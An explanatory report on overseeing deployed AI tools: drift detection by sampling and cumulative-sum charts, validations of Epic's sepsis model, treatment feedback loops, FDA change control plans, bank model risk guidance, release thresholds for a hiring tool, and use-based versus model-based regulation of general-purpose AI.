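The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With error rates of 0.04 and 0.06, the formula gives (0.384 + 0.200)² / 0.0004, or about 850 cases. The hospital would expect 34 errors in those cases at the normal rate and should investigate if it finds 46 or more.

| Error rate rises from 4% to | Cases to check | Time at 50 checks a week |
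|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,220 | 64 weeks |
| 6% | 850 | 17 weeks |
| 8% | 235 | 5 weeks |

If the tool handles 1,000 cases a week, a rise in its error rate from 4% to 6% adds 20 errors a week, or 340 over the 17 weeks. Even by the end, the hospital has a one in five chance of missing the change.

Focusing checks on the cases most likely to be affected saves more time than checking slightly more cases. If scanner B takes half the scans and its fault raises the overall error rate from 4% to 6%, the error rate on scanner B has doubled to 8%. A hospital that uses all 50 weekly checks on scanner B after the update can detect this in about five weeks. Random sampling is slow to detect problems in small groups. Patients who make up a tenth of cases contribute only five checks a week, so detecting a rise from 4% to 6% among them would take more than three years.

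Staff will want to check the results every week instead of waiting for all 850, but repeating the 5% test each week makes the chance of at least one false alarm much higher than 5%. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by using a limit chosen for repeated checks. It adds up the errors beyond the expected number, returns to zero whenever the total would become negative, and signals a problem when the total passes the limit.

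### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model, which scores each patient every 15 minutes, before outside researchers published a large test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

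The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, was 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising sepsis that doctors have already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

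Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version issued the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. They set the cut-offs so that each version would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

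| | Version 1, Michigan, 2021 study | Version 1, four systems, 2026 study | Version 2, four systems, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis patients alerted | 33% | 60% (set) | 60% (set) |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but 74% to 87% of alerted patients still did not have sepsis. Its AUC leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many or far too few alerts.

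Measured performance also depends on whether the evaluation covers whole hospital stays or single predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 by stay, but 0.62 by prediction. A patient who stays for a week receives hundreds of scores, and the whole-stay measure can credit the model for one high score among them. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

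Epic told the researchers that 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 still used version 1. That was four years after the Michigan study and three years after the replacement came out. The researchers did not examine why, but publishing a failure and supplying a better model were clearly not enough to end the use of version 1.

### When the tool's advice changes the outcome

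A tool that reads head scans doesn't affect whether a scan shows a bleed. A sepsis model's alert, however, prompts doctors to treat the patient, and if they prevent the sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the model issues 100 alerts, and 40 of those patients would deteriorate without prompt treatment. If treatment prevents 24 of these deteriorations, 24 correct alerts look like false alarms.

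| | If nobody acted on alerts | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that look right | 40% | 16% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 44% |

The model is equally good in both columns. A hospital that relied on the second column might retrain the model or switch it off, because the model's success had made its measured performance look worse.

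*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reviews several remedies. A hospital could withhold the alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on them, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. It could track deaths instead, but those also depend on whether staff follow the alerts and whether the treatment works. The paper proposes estimating how many deteriorations the treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, the alerts prevented deterioration in 2.4% of all patients, and 10% of patients had an alert. Dividing 2.4% by 10% gives 24 percentage points, and adding these to the 16% brings it back to 40%.

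The method recovered the true figures in simulations. In a real hospital, it needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. That estimate is wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, and nobody can tell from the data whether they did. The method also covers only tools that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient.

The bias can also make a tool look better than it is. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet a definition of sepsis that relies on those orders. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk for version 2, although sepsis rates at their sites had not changed. In intensive care, a prediction of death could lead doctors to limit treatment and so contribute to the death. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) suggests that such effects may be one reason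 so few of these models have entered routine use.

Lenders have a related problem. They never learn whether an applicant they rejected would have repaid, so their outcome data cannot reveal wrongful rejections.

Even the bleeding detector is partly affected. A bleed exists whether or not the tool flags it, but the hospital learns of it from a radiologist's report. If the radiologist reads unflagged scans less carefully, she will miss some of the same bleeds as the tool, and a comparison of flags with reports will count those scans as correctly unflagged. The blind second readings in an outcome audit can find these missed bleeds.

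### Incident reports and recalls

US medical device law requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, along with some malfunctions. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A recall may follow, which for software often means an update or a warning to users rather than removing the product.

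This system works better for a pump that stops than for a detector that misses a bleed. The man's record shows a three-hour wait in a busy department, and no one has an obvious reason to blame software that did nothing visible. A low number of reports can therefore mean either that a tool rarely fails or that staff rarely recognise its failures. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks manufacturers how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event. A "possible tool error" button in the worklist would collect many of these, but someone would need to read the entries.

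### Suspension and rollback

Once checks show that errors on scanner B have doubled, the hospital can stop sending that scanner's images to the tool and mark them "not analysed". It can do this the same day without changing the model, and patients on the other scanner still benefit from the tool. Radiologists should also recheck unflagged scans taken on scanner B since 1 March, which are easy to list from the log.

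The same approach works for a group of patients, such as those who have recently had brain surgery. They lose the tool's faster reading but avoid false reassurance. The approach is harder to apply to a hiring tool found to rank older applicants wrongly. Sending only their applications to a slower manual process would treat them differently because of their age, which may be unlawful, so the employer may have to suspend the tool for everyone.

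Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model, would not help in this case because the change was in the scanner, not the model. When an update is at fault, rollback is fast only if the provider has kept the old version, its cut-off and its connections to other systems in working order. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for a rollback and how they will track adverse events for each version. It also asks whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell patients if the difference matters clinically.

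### Changing a medical device under an agreed plan

The provider now wants to retrain the detector on the smoother images. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA, which gives providers a reason to put off improvements. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency review certain changes in advance.

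The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the provider will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the provider can make those changes without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

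The December 2024 edition describes a hypothetical tool, much like the bleeding detector, that analyses chest X-rays and moves likely cases of a misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue.

- **Permitted:** The provider retrains the model to raise its sensitivity and extends it to more X-ray machines. The plan named both changes, and the provider tested them as the plan required.
- **Excluded:** The provider uses the same images to train the model to detect a collapsed lung as well. It performs equally well on this task, but the plan did not mention it, so the provider needs a new submission.

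A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the provider tested it. In another of the agency's examples, a provider retrained software for ventilator settings as planned but had to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it needed a new submission.

The choice of baseline matters when a provider makes many small updates. If each update may lower sensitivity by up to two percentage points compared with the previous version, five updates could lower it by ten points without breaking the rule. In the agency's example of a patient monitor, the provider has to compare each new version with the original device, which limits the total loss to the allowed margin.

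### Validation and "effective challenge" in banks

Banks have managed similar problems with credit models for decades. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. They review its design, assumptions and data, and carry out an outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. If a loan model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. The bank then keeps monitoring whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Since defaults can take years, it might also track missed payments in the first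 few months as an early sign.

"Effective challenge" means critical analysis of a model by experts who can find its faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. In a hospital, the detector's project manager would lack the independence, and a junior analyst would probably lack the standing.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. This flexibility lets a bank spend less effort on minor models, but it also makes it harder for an internal reviewer to delay a profitable one, because she can no longer argue that the examiners will object.

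### When a supplier replaces the model

A city's permit assistant may change when the company that makes its underlying language model updates or retires that model, even if the city and its provider have done nothing. The same instructions can then produce different behaviour, as happened in the off-topic tests by Lei and colleagues.

The provider can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed, dated version of the model and negotiating a notice period before its withdrawal. Before a new version answers users, the provider should run it on real questions alongside the old one, without showing users its output. The provider should then reset every filter and confidence threshold, since a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in both versions. Under the AI Act, replacing the model in a high-risk system could count as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee the change in its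 original assessment and the change affects compliance.

A deployer may not learn that a supplier has replaced a model until its answers change. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code and data, but it still calls for banks to understand a purchased model's design and performance and to monitor its results. A city could detect an unannounced change by running a small, fixed set of test questions every night.

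### Complaints and appeals

People affected by a tool sometimes know facts that its monitoring cannot detect. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may know that she repaid a debt still listed in her file. She can report the error through a complaint or ask for a new decision through an appeal. When an organisation makes certain significant decisions about people solely by automated means, EU data protection law gives them the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

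The person who hears the appeal should be able to change the result. They should look at the new evidence before seeing the tool's score, which may otherwise anchor their decision as it did the first one. The lender should also treat a successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. If the tool read a repaid loan as unpaid because a credit bureau changed its file format, everyone whose data came from that bureau may have the same problem. The lender can use the log to find those people and correct the decisions about them without waiting for them to appeal.

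The number of appeals is a poor measure of the error rate, because people appeal only if they know about the decision, understand the reason for it and have time to object. If a lender receives few appeals from applicants with limited English, it may be treating them well, or they may be unable to read the letters it sends.

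## How can a product team choose and test these controls?

A successful appeal reveals a fault only after the tool has harmed someone. A product team can prevent some of that harm before release, while it is still designing the tool. The team usually consists of designers, engineers and a product manager, who sets its priorities.

### What the team can decide alone

*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) counts both product managers and interface designers as design practitioners because they make deliberate decisions that affect an application's design. For a tool that ranks job applicants for a hiring manager, those decisions include the following.

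| Decision | Example of a choice |
|---|---|
| Default | Open the list in order of score, or of application date |
| Wording | Label a score "82% fit", or "rated above 82% of applicants" |
| Workflow | Show the score before or after the applicant's answers |
| Permissions | Let every account holder use the ranking, or only trained managers |
| Logging | Record only the final decision, or also which applications the manager opened |
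| Measure of success | Count applicants processed per hour, or errors caught |

The team can't decide how much time an employer gives its hiring managers, or whether a manager may delay filling a job to review applicants again. Even a well-designed control can fail because of these limits. If 200 people apply and each records six minutes of answers, watching them all takes 20 hours. A manager with five hours can watch 50. If the tool lists applicants by score, highest first, the other 150 are the people it rated lowest, and nobody will notice if it underrated one of them. The team can reserve ten of the 50 places for applicants chosen at random from the rest, but only the employer can give the manager the 15 more hours needed to watch everyone.

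The team also has little control over a model it buys from another company. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. One could not tell what biases had gone into the models he used, or what values their makers had applied when adding safeguards. A team in that position can test the model on its own cases or change supplier, but it can't correct the training.

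### The Dagstuhl template and its hiring case

The template that Gaube and colleagues developed at the Dagstuhl seminar helps a team find gaps in its oversight before release. The team first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and their organisation. It then notes the overseers' goals, software, skills, authority and reporting lines at each of the three levels of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance). Finally, it sets out how the overseers monitor the tool, assess risks, decide and intervene.

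One of the worked examples is a hiring tool. Applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's fit from 0 to 100%. The hiring manager uses the ratings to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but can ignore them. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which can lower an applicant's rating. The errors are worse for people whose first language is not English.

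The hiring manager judges whether each rating is usable, with help from software that warns of poor sound and transcription errors. A technician monitors the ratings across groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether problems others report are fairness issues.

Filling in the template revealed that neither of the two designated overseers might take responsibility for a problem. The technician and the compliance officers can both stop the rating module, and each reports problems to the other. But the instructions leave every intervention to the overseers' training and discretion, and set no threshold at which anyone must act. If ratings for one group start to fall, the technician may send a warning and wait for the compliance officers to judge whether the ratings are fair, while they wait for the technician to fix the module. Gaube and colleagues conclude that the case needs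 clearer roles and accountability. Naming one person who must stop the module at a set limit would be a simple way to provide both.

The warning software in the example monitors the word error rate, which is roughly the share of words that the transcript gets wrong. Calculating it requires a correct transcript, which nobody has for a new applicant. A real product would have to estimate the rate, for instance from the speech model's confidence, and the team would have to test the estimate.

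### From harms to release thresholds

A completed template describes the oversight but can't show that it works, so the team also needs tests and limits. The team starts by stating the intended use, which for a version of this hiring tool might be: "This tool rates recorded answers in English from adults applying for customer-service jobs, to help a trained hiring manager decide whom to interview. It is not for automatic rejection, or for jobs on which we have not tested it."

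The team then lists what could go wrong and who would suffer. For each harm, it chooses a control, an owner, a test and a limit. The figures below are invented. A real team should set its own before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose limits that the tool already meets.

| Harm | Who bears it | Control | Owner | Test | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
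| Bad transcription lowers a suitable applicant's rating | Applicants with poor microphones or accents the software handles badly | Withhold the rating and ask the manager to watch the recording | Lead engineer | People transcribe 500 recordings and pick out those where the software got over 10% of words wrong | The tool still rates more than 5% of these |
| The tool underrates suitable people from one group | Applicants in that group | Compare groups before release and every month afterwards | Head of data science | Two assessors identify suitable applicants without seeing ratings; the team counts how many the tool puts in its top third | The data can't rule out a gap of 10 percentage points between groups |
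| The manager follows wrong ratings | Suitable applicants with low ratings, and the employer | Show the answers before the rating | Lead designer | Ten managers each review 100 applicants, ten of them with planted wrong ratings | Managers correct fewer than 60% of the planted errors, or spoil more than 5% of the correct ratings |
| Nobody stops a faulty tool | Everyone who applies in the meantime | One person must suspend the ratings at a set limit | Employer's head of recruitment | Send a simulated fault report during a trial | The ratings stay on for more than one working day |
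| An employer uses the tool for an untested job | Applicants for that job | Accounts work only for tested jobs | Product manager | Try to set up 30 untested jobs | Any attempt succeeds |
| A rejected applicant can't get a mistake corrected | That applicant | A letter that names a contact and a deadline | Product manager | Ask 20 people to request a review, using only the letter | Fewer than 18 manage it |

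Each row has a single owner, so that two people can't each leave the job to the other. One of the owners works for the employer, so the product team can't complete the plan unless at least one customer agrees to a trial.

The limit for group differences applies to the whole 95% confidence interval, so a tool can fail even when the measured gap is zero. Suppose the tool puts 60% of suitable applicants from each of two groups in its top third. With 100 suitable applicants per group, the interval for the gap runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points, so the tool fails and the team has to collect more data. With 400 per group, the interval runs from about −7 to +7 points, and the tool passes.

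A more familiar rule would stop the release only if the gap were statistically significant. Under that rule, a tool with a gap is more likely to pass if the test is small. With 100 applicants per group, rates of 60% and 47% would not differ significantly, so a tool with a 13-point gap would pass. The MASAI trial of breast screening avoided this problem in the same way as the table, by requiring its data to rule out too large an increase in missed cancers.

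The test depends on the assessors' judgment. If they share a prejudice with the people who rated the 1,000 earlier applicants, an unfair tool can pass. New York's impact ratio doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for which applicants were suitable.

Choosing the fairness measure in advance also prevents a team from picking measures afterwards to argue that its model is fair. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. In one, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting applicants' or customers' sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details.

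The reviewer test's 5% limit comes from the earlier calculation of when a review does more good than harm. If the tool misjudges 10% of applicants and hiring managers correct 60% of those errors, reviews do more good than harm only if managers wrongly change fewer than 6.7% of the correct ratings, so a 5% limit leaves a small margin. At six minutes per applicant, the 1,000 reviews take 100 hours of hiring managers' time, and the product manager needs senior management's support to pay for it.

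### Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction

Designers who want a starting point for the controls often turn to the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, which Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2019. As *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) explains, the 18 guidelines cover first use, ongoing interaction, errors and long-term use. Three of them apply to the hiring tool as follows:

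- **Make clear how well the system can do what it can do.** Beside a rating of 82%, the screen could state how many past applicants with similar ratings the assessors had found suitable.
- **Time services based on context.** The tool could hold back its rating until the manager has watched the answers, as in the experiments on forcing steps.
- **Mitigate social biases.** The tool should not mark people down for an accent, and any comments it writes should not describe the same answer as "confident" from a man and "aggressive" from a woman.

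None of the three guidelines includes a limit, so a team could claim to follow the last one whether the gap between groups was 2 points or 20. The guidelines are useful for thinking of controls, but the team still has to decide how much each control must achieve.

*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) describes company guidelines of this kind as based on the companies' own design and development work. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) reports that Amershi and colleagues tested their guidelines by asking practitioners whether each one was clear and whether they could find examples of it. This is good evidence that designers can apply the guidelines, but it doesn't show that users make fewer mistakes with products that follow them.

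The team also has to decide how its designers and engineers will work together. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* collected 249 guidelines from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other industry sources, and found that they stress combining AI with interface design but don't explain how the two groups should collaborate. For the hiring tool, a designer might plan to show a warning for unreliable transcripts without knowing that the engineers can't detect them.

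Generative tools are harder to test. Deng and colleagues report that teams struggle to define a "fair" output when a model can write almost anything about almost anyone. Standard fairness software, built for models that sort cases into categories, can't assess an inappropriate tone or an invented claim. If the hiring tool gained a language model that summarised each interview, the test of ratings would miss a biased summary. The team could have the model summarise 200 transcripts twice, changing only the applicant's name, and ask people to compare the summaries without knowing which name was used for each.

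More recent guidance covers AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) derived 14 principles from 106 papers. Three of the researchers checked the principles by evaluating existing agents with them, and the team then used them to look for problems in nine real products. As with the 2019 guidelines, these checks test whether designers can use the principles, but the effect on users' errors remains unknown.

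### Designing the overseer's job

A hiring manager who goes from judging applicants to checking a tool's judgements has a different and possibly duller job. The 2025 workshops by Faas and colleagues are among the few studies of how that change feels and what an interface can do about it. The 12 participants were computer science students and psychology researchers with experience of grading. Each group of three met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, they checked the AI-graded test answers described earlier, then discussed what they needed. In the second, they built paper mock-ups of a better interface.

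Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues, students or the AI itself. Understanding their role was surprisingly difficult because the test papers looked like ordinary grading, and people slipped back into grading them. Two groups therefore left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and had only a button to finish the task. One of them also separated finding errors from correcting them.

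To explain these reactions, Faas and colleagues used SMART, an organisational psychology model of what makes work satisfying. They derived twelve points for designers to consider, grouped under the model's five headings. The last column shows how they apply to hiring.

| Heading | Points to consider | Example for the hiring manager |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate list of borderline applicants |
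| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the role; feedback | A monthly count of the errors she caught and missed |
| Autonomy | Choice of timing; choice of method | A way to save a difficult case for later |
| Relationships | With colleagues; with affected people; with the AI | A button that asks a colleague for a second opinion |
| Tolerable demands | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflicting roles | A number of cases she can finish in the time she has |

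The main lesson here from work-design theory is that an interface can't fix every problem with a job. A progress bar may make 200 recordings feel more manageable, but the manager still has only five hours for 20 hours of video. Faas and colleagues therefore advise supervisors not to assign unmanageable responsibilities, and suggest combining monotonous oversight with other work.

Some of the participants' ideas would need changing for a hiring tool. One group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing students' funniest answers, which would seriously breach privacy if the answers came from job applicants. Other participants wanted to talk to a human-like AI colleague, but Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias and overreliance. If the team removes the accept button, the log no longer shows whether the manager checked a rating or never saw it, so the tool would have to record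 which applications she opened.

The workshops are better evidence of what overseers want than of what makes them effective. The participants had no urgent decisions to make, and nobody tested whether people who used the proposed interfaces caught more errors. A team could check this for its own product by running the planted-error test on two versions of the screen.

### Who can stop a release?

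Earlier research described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product ships. The product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed instead saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior managers. Some assumed that another team had already checked the product. Suppose the hiring tool fails a test a week before launch. If engineers expect the product manager to decide whether to ship it, and she expects her superiors to decide, the company has the same problem as the two overseers in the Dagstuhl case.

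The interviews also suggest why a product manager might hesitate to delay a launch. One said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" meant.

The steps respondents had taken were largely ones they could take without permission. About 47% had taken steps to protect private data, which one person can often do alone. Only 30% had tested for bias, 25% had audited a generative tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means trying to make the tool fail. One in five had done nothing on the list.

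Organisational support was associated with more of this work. Respondents whose employer had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues call this 14 times more likely, but the odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood. If 4% of people without a policy had done the testing, 14 times the odds would mean about 37% of people with one, or roughly nine times as many. That would still be a large difference, but the survey can't show that the policies caused it, because companies that write policies may also be more likely to employ testers. Google funded the study, and the answers are self-reported.

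In the much larger review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of 161 papers similarly mention that companies put responsible-AI work behind other development. Teams often have to fit fairness tests into schedules that product teams set, which leaves time for only superficial checks. Leaders frequently resist calls for this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have even less capacity for it.

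Since about 2023, more companies have gained specialist staff and established procedures for fairness testing, and some managers now assess employees partly on the quality of their documentation. But most of these papers rely on interviews, and only two of the 161 report controlled experiments. So although the papers are good evidence of what practitioners experience, they are weak evidence of how often anyone stops a release.

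### Answering the pressure to launch

These findings support the objection that a team rewarded for adoption and speed will choose easy tests and generous limits. Relying on what users like won't correct this, as the experiments on forcing steps showed.

The most direct approach inside the company is to set written release criteria. The team agrees on limits before testing, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date signs off on the results. A senior executive can still release a tool that fails, but must record the reason under their own name. Deng and colleagues report that leading firms now require AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment. The weakness is that the company sets the thresholds and can lower them.

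Customers can make that harder through procurement, the process of choosing and contracting for what they buy. An employer could attach the table of harms to its contract, require the provider to run the tests on the employer's own past applicants, and hold back part of the fee until the tool passes. It could also demand access to the logs, notice of model changes and the right to suspend the tool without penalty. Some evidence suggests that customer pressure works. In two of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it.

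However, procurement mainly protects the buyer, and most of the harms in the table fall on applicants. An employer with 200 applicants for five jobs loses little if the tool overlooks some suitable ones, and it may care more about filling the jobs quickly. It has a strong reason to insist on the fairness test only if unfair ratings could also harm the employer.

Regulation and liability can create that cost. Practitioners often cite legal risk to win resources for responsible-AI work, and Deng and colleagues consider this a powerful argument, especially in companies with an established legal department. A few of the studies covered fields with existing privacy or anti-discrimination laws, including human resources. Organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or expert staff to do it, so legal duties seem to lead more reliably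 to testing requirements than to good testing.

Liability also depends on people being able to prove what happened to them. Jake Moffatt could show the tribunal what Air Canada's chatbot had told him and how much it had cost him. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know what rating she received, whether the manager watched her recording or how the tool rated similar people. She could learn the first two from the provider's log and the third from its group tests, so a right to see those records would make the threat of a claim much more credible.

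## How do these controls differ from the governance of general-purpose AI?

A team that builds a hiring tool can set release limits in advance because it knows what the tool is for. A company that trains a general-purpose model can't do the same, since its customers choose the uses, many of them after release. Lawmakers have responded by adding rules on the models themselves to older rules on particular uses, such as hiring and credit. Wang and colleagues argue that regulation should still rely mainly on rules about uses.

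### Why one set of rules does not fit both

Tools for hiring, credit and tenant screening use different techniques, but they all help someone make decisions about people. They raise the same concerns about fairness, privacy and notice, so one law can cover them all. A general-purpose model can also screen tenants, but it can write children's stories, contracts or computer code too, and those uses raise different concerns. The uses share the model's technical properties, such as its size or the amount of computing used to train it. Regulators can measure these properties easily, but Wang and colleagues consider them poor guides to harm. In their view, rules on the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

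A rule written for one kind of model can also make little sense for the other. For example, a New Mexico bill required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. A lender can list the factors in a loan model, such as income, debts and payment history, but nobody can produce such a list for a language model's answer.

According to Wang and colleagues, task-specific systems also led policymakers to expect evaluations to be targeted, well-scoped, and reproducible. A targeted evaluation measures how well the system does its job. A well-scoped one covers the system's intended uses and the inputs that go with them. A reproducible one gives the same result when another evaluator repeats it. The table applies these criteria to a loan model, a general-purpose model, and, as a mixed case, an assistant that answers residents' questions about welfare benefits.

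| | Loan model | General-purpose model | Benefits assistant built on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Measures whether borrowers repay as predicted | No single job to measure, so tests of reasoning or language stand in | Measures correct answers about benefit rules |
| Well scoped | Known inputs, such as income and debts | Anything a user can type | Benefit questions, plus whatever else users type |
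| Reproducible | Same inputs, same score | Results shift with prompts and fine-tuning | Only roughly, and only while the model and its instructions stay fixed |

Wang and colleagues call the link between tests of general abilities and performance on real tasks tenuous. They also doubt that testing a model alone could show much about the harm it might cause, because harm depends on who uses a product and what an organisation does with the output. Their example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm.

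A January 2024 commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued that evaluators can foresee most of a lending model's harms because nobody would use it for an unrelated task such as ranking coffee shops. With a general-purpose model, evaluators first need to know how people use it, and the companies hold the usage logs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published analyses of how people use their assistants. These mostly sort conversations into broad categories such as writing and coding, which are probably too coarse to show that a welfare office has begun using an assistant to decide claims.

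General-purpose models also raise legal issues that seldom arise with a loan model. They can reproduce a copyrighted work, invent a damaging claim about a real person or, at worst, help somebody make a biological weapon. Weapons regulators traditionally act before the evidence is certain, while copyright law uses its own tests to separate protected works from permitted copies. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that a single AI framework could serve both areas or would put the right experts in charge.

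Responsibility is also harder to trace for general-purpose AI. The developer of a loan model often works with the lender and can foresee what might go wrong. The company behind a general-purpose model may never hear of the benefits assistant, and the law is generally reluctant to hold people liable for harms they couldn't foresee. Under American product-liability law, a parts supplier is liable if the part was defective, if fitting made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in fitting it. This rule works for a car's brake because the brake remains a separate part, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court would have to work out which company caused which behaviour.

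### The case for regulating uses

A rule based on technical properties can miss harmful systems and restrict harmless ones. Wang and colleagues discuss limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Such a limit could exempt a small model that spreads misinformation but apply to a large one used for climate research. It also becomes outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

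Companies may also design around a rule that targets a particular technique. EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA. According to Wang and colleagues, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be at least as risky. A rule on use is harder to avoid. For example, a law that requires tests from anyone who uses software to decide benefit claims applies to both a simple formula and the largest language model.

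Wang and colleagues would accept rules on technical properties as a last resort, if they meet three conditions:

- **Rules on uses are demonstrably impractical.** A nuclear accident does severe and irreversible damage, so regulators control materials and facilities instead of waiting for harm.
- **The risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology.** Image generators can produce sexual images of real people immediately, cheaply and at scale. The law could require filters in the generators themselves.
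- **The benefits outweigh the harms.** Supporters of bans on facial recognition argue that its danger to privacy is greater than its value for security.

A benefits tool will rarely meet the first condition. An office can check a sample of decisions for errors, and claimants can appeal errors that affect them.

Even for catastrophic risks, Wang and colleagues would consider more than the model itself. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills as well as information. Governments can screen orders for biological materials and license the researchers who handle them. A regulator would then ask which of these barriers AI weakens. A model that explains the science makes the knowledge easier to acquire, but the person would probably still need the materials.

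### What only the model's developer can find

The exception for catastrophic risks considerably strengthens the opposing argument. Tests of a benefits assistant cover benefits, so no sensible test set would include a question about growing a pathogen. The underlying model may still be able to answer one, and people can reach it through another product with weaker controls.

The criticism that general tests predict real performance poorly matters less for general-purpose models than for single-domain tools. Before a welfare office buys an assistant, it needs to know the error rate on its own kind of questions, which a general test can't measure. A developer can decide that a general-purpose model needs stronger safeguards after finding just one reliable way to get serious help with a weapon from it. Finding none doesn't show that the existing safeguards are enough, because the testers may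 have asked in the wrong way.

Fixes to a general-purpose model can also reach users faster. Hospitals were slow to replace the first version of Epic's sepsis model, but a supplier that hosts a language model can correct it for every customer on the same day, though product teams may not have tested the update by then. Suppliers of open-weight models can't correct the copies that people have already downloaded.

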